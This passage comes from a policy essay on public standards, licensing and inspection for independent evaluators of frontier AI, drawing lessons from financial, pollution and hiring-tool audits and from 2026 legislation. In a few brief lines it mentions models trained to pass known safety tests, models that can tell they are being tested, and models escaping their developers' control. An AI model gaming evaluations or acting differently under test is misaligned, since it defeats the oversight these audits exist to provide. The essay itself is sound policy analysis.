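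The threat to Andersen's reputation did not deter the people who made the decisions about Enron, although the firm had worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion a year and stood to lose far more than Enron could pay it. The partners who handled the account depended heavily on that one client, while the damage from a ruined name fell on the whole firm. Andersen's punishment was about as severe as a market can deliver. Clients deserted it within months, and it was finished as an auditor by the end of 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction for obstructing justice in 2005, too late to save the firm.

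Other auditors had not caught the problem either. Large firms used to check one another's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report shortly after Enron collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Duflo and colleagues describe it as a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell their clients, but it did not go as far as Gujarat's experiment. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies also still pay the firms that audit them.

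The PCAOB's inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. They select some of a firm's audits and examine the working papers to check whether the auditors collected enough evidence for their opinion. They do not repeat the whole audit, so an audit they find deficient may still have reached the right conclusion.

The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms on their territory while others allowed it. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating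 profits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. Both studies suggest that inspections help, but they rely on indirect signs of quality, since nobody knows the true state of every company's books.

Two decades of inspection have not made deficient audits rare. PCAOB staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, up from 29% in 2020. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure overstates how common deficient audits are, and the rise could reflect stricter inspectors as well as worse audits. In 2019 KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, paid the SEC $50 million after some of its staff used leaked information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect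 to revise the papers beforehand. An AI model trained on the questions used to test it has a similar advantage.

Inspection of this kind could work for frontier AI even if disasters are very rare, because an inspector can see before any disaster happens that an evaluator stopped most of its runs too early, ignored broken tools or never read the transcripts. But PCAOB inspectors compare an auditor's work with established auditing standards, and there are also detailed rules on what accounts should contain. An inspector of AI evaluators could check whether they had followed their own plan, but would have much less basis for judging whether the plan was good enough.

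### A metric without a pass mark

New York City has tried almost the reverse of Gujarat's system, with an official measure of bias but no limit on it. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and sex bias, and publish the results.

The city's rules specify the metric. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35% ÷ 50%, or 0.7. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with it once it publishes the figure. But that employer has a good reason not to publish, because other discrimination laws still apply.

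Employers also judge whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The researchers could not show that any of the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a report might not use a tool covered by the law, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have hidden the report. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said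 that the law did not apply to them.

Nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. However, Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, some of whom said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market broke the four-fifths rule. Several interviewees had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published ratios could be high because the tools were fair, but if employers publish mainly good results, the ratios would be high even if many tools were biased.

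The interviews also show how much an official metric can leave undecided. The law binds employers, but the companies that sell the tools hold most of the data, and auditors struggled to get it. One auditor said the guidance on selecting data was so thin that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

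Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) confirmed these fears in *Auditing the Audits*, using a later and larger collection of all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about 53% of audits with 25 ratios each would contain at least one such ratio.

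Auditors calculated the official metric in different ways. The metric is a ratio that compares each group with the most selected group, so it can never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Some audits replaced real applicants' scores with scores from a random-number generator, which cannot be used to measure how the tool treats people. Race or sex data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Under an extreme assumption about the missing data, the true values of 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, 28% could have been.

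The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. City officials had found one apparent violation among 32 companies. When the comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

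DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it would gain from stronger enforcement. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The law did create a public record where none had existed, and some auditors said it had made their clients think about bias for the first time. One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which is "always pretty awful" but necessary for the later ones.

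With a pass mark of 0.8, applicants could have seen which tools were unacceptable. But employers could still have exempted themselves, and those that didn't could have chosen the auditor and much of the data. Gujarat's experience suggests that the city would then have received many reports with results just above 0.8.

Auditors of hiring tools have an easier job than evaluators of frontier models, because a tool that screens thousands of applicants produces many decisions to count. But the main weaknesses of New York's law did not depend on how rare or new the harm was, so they apply almost unchanged to frontier AI. Like New York's employers, the companies in the White House accord pick their own auditors, and Anthropic itself judges when its policy requires outside review.

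### The cases side by side

Only the Gujarat experiment isolates a cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the new incentives and kept the pollution limits the same. None of these cases adds a public standard while keeping incentives the same. The evidence that a standard helps is therefore less direct, and rests mainly on the ESG raters' disagreement without one and on how Gujarat's back-checkers and the PCAOB's inspectors used theirs.

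| Case | Public standard | Auditors' incentives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes, with legal limits | Bad: plant chooses and pays | Auditors hid most violations |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The same | Much better: random assignment, central pay, back-checks | About 80% fewer false passes; the dirtiest plants cut pollution |
| ESG ratings | No | Fairly sound: investors pay | Wide disagreement |
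| Mortgage securities before 2008 | No; agencies' own methods | Bad: issuer chooses and pays | Top grades that mostly did not last |
| US company audits before 2002 | Yes | Bad: client pays, and buys other services | Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts |
| US company audits under the PCAOB | Yes | Better: inspections and fines, but client still pays | Signs of improvement; many deficient audits remain |
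| Local Law 144 | Partly: a metric but no pass mark | Bad: employer judges coverage and picks auditor | Few published audits, many of them unreliable |

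## Who could write and enforce a public standard

New York City gave its auditors a metric, but it didn't set a pass mark, vet the auditors or inspect their work. A public standard for frontier AI would need all four, but different bodies could provide them. In American accounting, the private Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts, while the PCAOB sets the rules for audits and inspects the auditors.

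Seven kinds of organization could plausibly help write or enforce a public standard. They differ in how much they know about frontier models, how fast they can act, how easily developers or politicians could pressure them, and what penalties they could impose on an evaluator for bad work.

### The candidates

A government measurement institute such as NIST seems well suited to write test procedures, because it doesn't depend on developers for its income and can keep test data secret. But measurement institutes usually publish a method and let others decide what result is good enough. NIST's latest draft framework for AI testing leaves even the choice of test to others. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital choosing software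 could use such a framework, but two evaluators of a frontier model could both follow it and build tests with almost nothing in common. NIST is also not a regulator, so it cannot fine or suspend an evaluator.

A body modelled on the PCAOB could write and enforce a public standard. It would register evaluators, inspect a sample of their files to check that they had run the tests they reported, and fine or ban those that hadn't. It could also run proficiency tests with planted flaws. A compulsory levy on developers could fund it. However, its inspectors would need a standard to judge evaluators against, so the body would have to wait for one or write its own. Politicians would probably have some influence over it too, as they do over the PCAOB, whose board members the SEC appoints.

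Accreditation is a milder form of the same idea, because an accreditation body can withdraw its approval but not fine anyone. Losing accreditation hurts an evaluator only if a law or a large buyer requires evaluators to have it. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first. He says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and that a LinkedIn profile can sound amazing without showing whether the person has done the work.

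*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes a more ambitious proposal, in which private organisations would do most of the regulating. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of harm, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and would lose their licences if the outcome were worse than promised. Independent verification organisations are a version of this idea, and Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted them in several American states.

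The scheme is attractive because officials don't need to understand the methods as long as they can measure the outcome. This would work well for delivery robots, because a city can count the pedestrians they injure, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a lax organisation has verified 20 models, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, far more than any government should tolerate. The chance that none of them causes one in three years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The organisation would more likely than not have a clean record after three years, and the government would learn that it was lax only when a catastrophe happened. Officials would therefore have to judge the methods in advance, which requires the technical staff that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

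The evaluators' own association, the AI Evaluator Forum, already has those staff and could probably revise its standard, AEF-1, within weeks of discovering a problem. It could also expel a member who broke the rules, but developers could still hire that member. And since its members need developers' permission to see unreleased models, they may hesitate to write rules that developers would reject.

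Developers could write a standard jointly. They know the models best, and the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. But they would be setting the pass mark for their own products. Six companies could also put an evaluator out of business by no longer hiring it, and they would have more reason to do this to a strict evaluator than to a careless one.

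Formal standards bodies such as ISO and IEC have rules for hearing objections, and accreditation bodies around the world already check certifiers against ISO and IEC documents. But the standards bodies are slow, and a large company can more easily pay an employee to attend years of committee meetings than a small research group can.

Insurers have helped create safety standards before. Underwriters Laboratories began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, who could learn from many past fires. Insurers today have no such record for AI catastrophes, and for now many would rather exclude AI from their policies than study it.

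| Candidate | Expertise in frontier AI | Speed | Independence from developers | Independence from politics | Power over a bad evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government measurement institute | Good if well funded | Moderate | Good, but needs access | Varies by country | None without a new law |
| PCAOB-like body | Would have to recruit it | Slow to set up | Good if a levy pays for it | Partial | Fines and bans |
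| Independent verification organisations | Good | Fast | Poor if developers choose them | Depends on who licenses them | Government can revoke a licence |
| Evaluators' association | Very good | Fast | Partial | Good | Expulsion |
| Developers jointly | Best | Fast | None | Fair | Can stop hiring it, even if it is right |
| Formal standards bodies | Uneven | Slow | Partial | Fairly good | Loss of accreditation |
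| Insurers | Poor on catastrophes | Moderate | Partial; developers are customers | Good | Can ignore its reports |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The people who know the most about frontier models mostly work for or depend on developers, while the bodies that could punish an evaluator would have to learn how the evaluations work.

### Which work suits public bodies

Other industries have faced the same choice and divided the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine American and European audit regimes, including those for aircraft safety, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They split each audit into three stages (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded who carried out each one.

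Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and poorly understood, where a company's claims were hard to check, and where the auditor would see dangerous or secret information. They also did more in industries with only a few companies, which are easier for a public body to keep up with. In nuclear cybersecurity, public inspectors collect evidence alongside the plant's own staff and then judge it themselves. Radio devices are much less dangerous, and there are far too many models for officials to test, so private laboratories do most of the testing.

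For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need deep access to a model. Private firms under public oversight could check companies' governance and security and run standard tests through the same interface ordinary customers use.

For the network-intrusion claim, this arrangement would have a private auditor check whether anyone at the company reads the monitor's alerts. A private laboratory could run the standard break-in tasks. A government team would remove the model's safeguards and test for the worst the model could do, partly because a full record of that test would be a manual for attackers.

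The study describes how governments have arranged audits but provides much less evidence on whether the arrangements worked. One of its examples of mainly private auditing is the auditing of company accounts, which failed at Enron. Some of its measurements are also crude. For instance, it uses the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cares about an industry's risks.

They also roughly estimate that if AI turns out to be as critical as nuclear power or aviation, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people for auditing, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, which would pay for 50 employees if each cost $200,000, including equipment and office space.

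### What the law provides so far

California has come closest to creating independent verification organisations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria by which it will designate these organisations. Applicants must show expertise and independence, and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. Designated organisations may charge developers market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads it or develops a conflict of interest.

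The state approves the evaluators, who largely write the tests themselves. Developers do not have to hire an evaluator, whereas Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on compulsory demand.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials to write voluntary AI safety standards, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The signed law keeps the procedure for approving evaluators but omits the commission, which might have given them a common test. The agency must instead convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help it identify standards that others have written.

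A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The law also prohibits unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. That ban may apply only to audits required by state law, which is how the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of an earlier version, defines them. If that definition survived, a developer could still hire an unregistered auditor for a voluntary audit.

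Illinois's SB 315 is nearly the reverse of California's SB 813. It requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and to write, publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on both bills, mentions no state licence for the auditor. Developers may eventually be able to meet the Illinois requirement by using evaluators that California has designated. Virginia has only ordered a study, which should recommend how the state could license AI auditors.

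The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, sets out the most detailed scheme. The director of the federal AI testing centre would license independent verification organisations. Each developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one within a year and have a new audit every six months. The developer would choose which licensed organisation to hire, but would have to show it unredacted records and let it talk to staff. A developer that refused could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

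An applicant for a licence would again propose its own benchmarks, but the director would have to find every element of its plan adequate. The director could also order an extra audit to reproduce a finding, the back-check that worked in Gujarat. The director would have to revoke a licence if the licensed organisation lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

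"Safe enough" has an unusual meaning here, which is that the developer's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the likelihood and the severity of a catastrophe. Suppose a model promises $200 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. An evaluator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and pass the model, while one who puts the chance at 3% would calculate $300 billion and fail it. Both would be applying the law honestly, because no existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. If the model promised $2 trillion in benefits, it would pass even with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

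Regulations could make this more precise. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary set thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk, which might amount to a public pass mark. That power would last three years, and the whole audit system would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough". Without licensing, developers would presumably choose from evaluators that no public body had vetted. The lack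 of licensing is odd because, under Anthropic's own policy, third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate.

In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The developer picks the evaluator and proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable. The European Commission can question that choice. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and these experts would not depend on the developer for the job.

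| Provision | Status | Who sets the criteria | Who approves the evaluator | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Evaluator proposes its own methods | State agency | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law | Developer, through its framework | No licensing reported | Yes, every year |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Law; orders a study | Undecided | Undecided | No |
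| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluator proposes; federal director must agree | Federal director | Yes, every six months for large developers |
| EU code of practice | In use; developers choose whether to sign | Developer, subject to the Commission's questions | Developer | Yes, with exceptions |

Lawmakers have made more progress on who may evaluate AI systems than on what counts as a pass. This is understandable, because a state agency can check for conflicts of interest without knowing how to test a frontier model. But licensing evaluators without defining a pass leaves them free to disagree with one another, as the ESG raters did.

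### The American testing centre and the White House

The federal draft would give a great deal of power to one small office, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the next director resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then. During the summer the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

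On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former government officials who did not want to be named. Critics worried that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its British counterpart has about eight times its budget.

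The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, replying instead that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had already invited to help manage the centre. An official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

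This may be true, since a government that vets models before release needs its testers and decision-makers to talk to each other, and neither report offers evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But an administration that has promised the public American leadership in AI has a reason to dislike a finding that an American model is dangerous, and it could withhold that finding without falsifying anything. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its results with anyone else's, so it can't serve as a public reference, however honest its staff are.

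Some political control is proper, because people whom voters can remove should decide how much risk the public bears. A well-designed system would let elected officials set the pass mark publicly and in advance, but give them, including the president, no say in measurements such as whether a model completed 12 of 50 break-in tasks. It would also help to give the director a fixed term, send the results to Congress and the White House on the same day, and have another country's institute repeat some of the tests.

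The June draft has few of these protections. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. The evaluators' full reports would go to the director, and the draft exempts those reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets journalists and others request government records. Some secrecy is reasonable for reports that describe how to misuse a model. But if an evaluator failed a model and the director ignored the result, outsiders might never find out.

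### Objections to a public standard

Even a perfectly independent body might do harm by writing a standard too early, or by writing one at all.

Developers will train their models to pass the test. This is more worrying for safety tests than for school exams, because a pupil who studies last year's questions at least learns some mathematics, while a model trained to refuse fifty known requests for help with an attack may still agree to a new one.

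The usual reply is to publish the criteria and hide the questions, which NIST is already doing in AITE, its blind-testing programme. Someone gives NIST a task and an original, unpublished dataset. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed environment. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), the public will see each model's name, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty.

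So far AITE shows only that the arrangement is possible. It started in July with three tests and results from a single model. None of the tests measures dangerous abilities, there is no pass mark, and participation is voluntary. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

Keeping the questions secret would be harder if a frontier developer refused to hand over its model's weights. The model would then have to run on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record every question. Suppose the organiser has 1,000 hidden questions and uses 100 for each test, never giving the same developer the same question twice. A developer that releases a model every two months would have seen them all in 20 months. A public body would therefore need an ongoing budget for writing new questions. Hidden questions also don't help if the model can tell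 that it is being tested.

**The standard's tests will soon be out of date, but its criteria can last much longer.** At a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is between METR's estimate and AISI's, the length of task a model can complete would grow 256-fold in three years. The criterion "The model must not enable an amateur to shut down a hospital's network" will make as much sense in ten years as it does now, although today's tasks for testing it will be useless.

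This is a good reason to have different people write the criteria and the tests. Officials could set the criteria and rarely change them, while a technical body replaced the tests every few months. Each version would have an expiry date, so an obsolete test would lapse unless somebody renewed it. But every revision would give developers a new chance to lobby for easier tests. To show whether the tests had become easier, the technical body could run the old and new versions on the same few models and publish both sets of scores. If every model scored higher on the new version, the body would have to explain why.

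**A public standard will lock in tests while the science is still immature.** The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and adds that there is little agreement on the key risks. A bad official test could last for years and discourage research into better ones. Berg, Jay and colleagues had the same worry about a standard ESG rating.

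Fathom answers that standards should be "floors, not ceilings", setting the minimum that an evaluation has to cover and letting evaluators add to it. This works well for procedures, because nobody is likely to regret requiring evaluators to read a sample of transcripts, report the token budget and save the exact version of the model for a back-check. It works less well for the pass mark, because a developer that has cleared the official minimum can reasonably ask why it should do more.

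Waiting to set a public standard also has drawbacks. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps to define "good" with the client "a hundred percent of the time". Those definitions are no more scientific than a public one would be, and the client influences them. In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and medical products, public bodies first did much of the auditing themselves, learnt from it, and passed more of it to private auditors as the guidelines became clearer. A public body could similarly treat its first pass marks for AI as provisional, and start with dangers that are relatively easy to test, such as network intrusion. It would be much too early to set a pass mark for whether a model is "aligned".

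One fear is that a public standard will shield companies from liability, because a company that has met every requirement can tell a court that it did what the government asked. The law firm Pillsbury considered whether an early version of SB 813 would give developers a clear defence in court if an independent body had certified them. Such a defence would have encouraged developers to look for the easiest certificate available. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit about harm but does not settle it. This seems about right, because the developer gets some credit for having been examined and the victim can still argue that the examination was poor.

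The federal draft would protect the evaluators instead. A licensed organisation could not be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited unless it had committed wilful misconduct, and an organisation that followed the rules and the director's guidance could not be found to have done so. There is a case for some protection, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator, and Fathom reports that open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field. But near-total immunity removes one of the few reasons for an evaluator to do more than the guidance requires. A cap on damages at several times the evaluator's fee would still penalise carelessness without putting careful evaluators out of business.

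**A public standard will favour large firms.** This is a limited concern for developers, at least under the federal draft. For a company with $500 million in revenue, two audits a year at $1 million each would cost 0.4% of revenue, and smaller companies would be exempt from the audits.

Small evaluators have more to fear from the draft's licensing rule. Before granting a licence, the director would have to find an applicant's plan adequate for every category of catastrophic risk in the draft, from biological weapons to models that escape their developers' control. A big accounting firm could hire specialists to cover every category, but a group of fifteen people who are unusually good at finding network-intrusion skills in models could not. The group would probably become a subcontractor to the accounting firm, which would sign the report. Licensing evaluators separately for each kind of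 risk would avoid this, and it would also fit *AuditBench*'s finding that a tool can be good at finding one flaw and poor at finding another.
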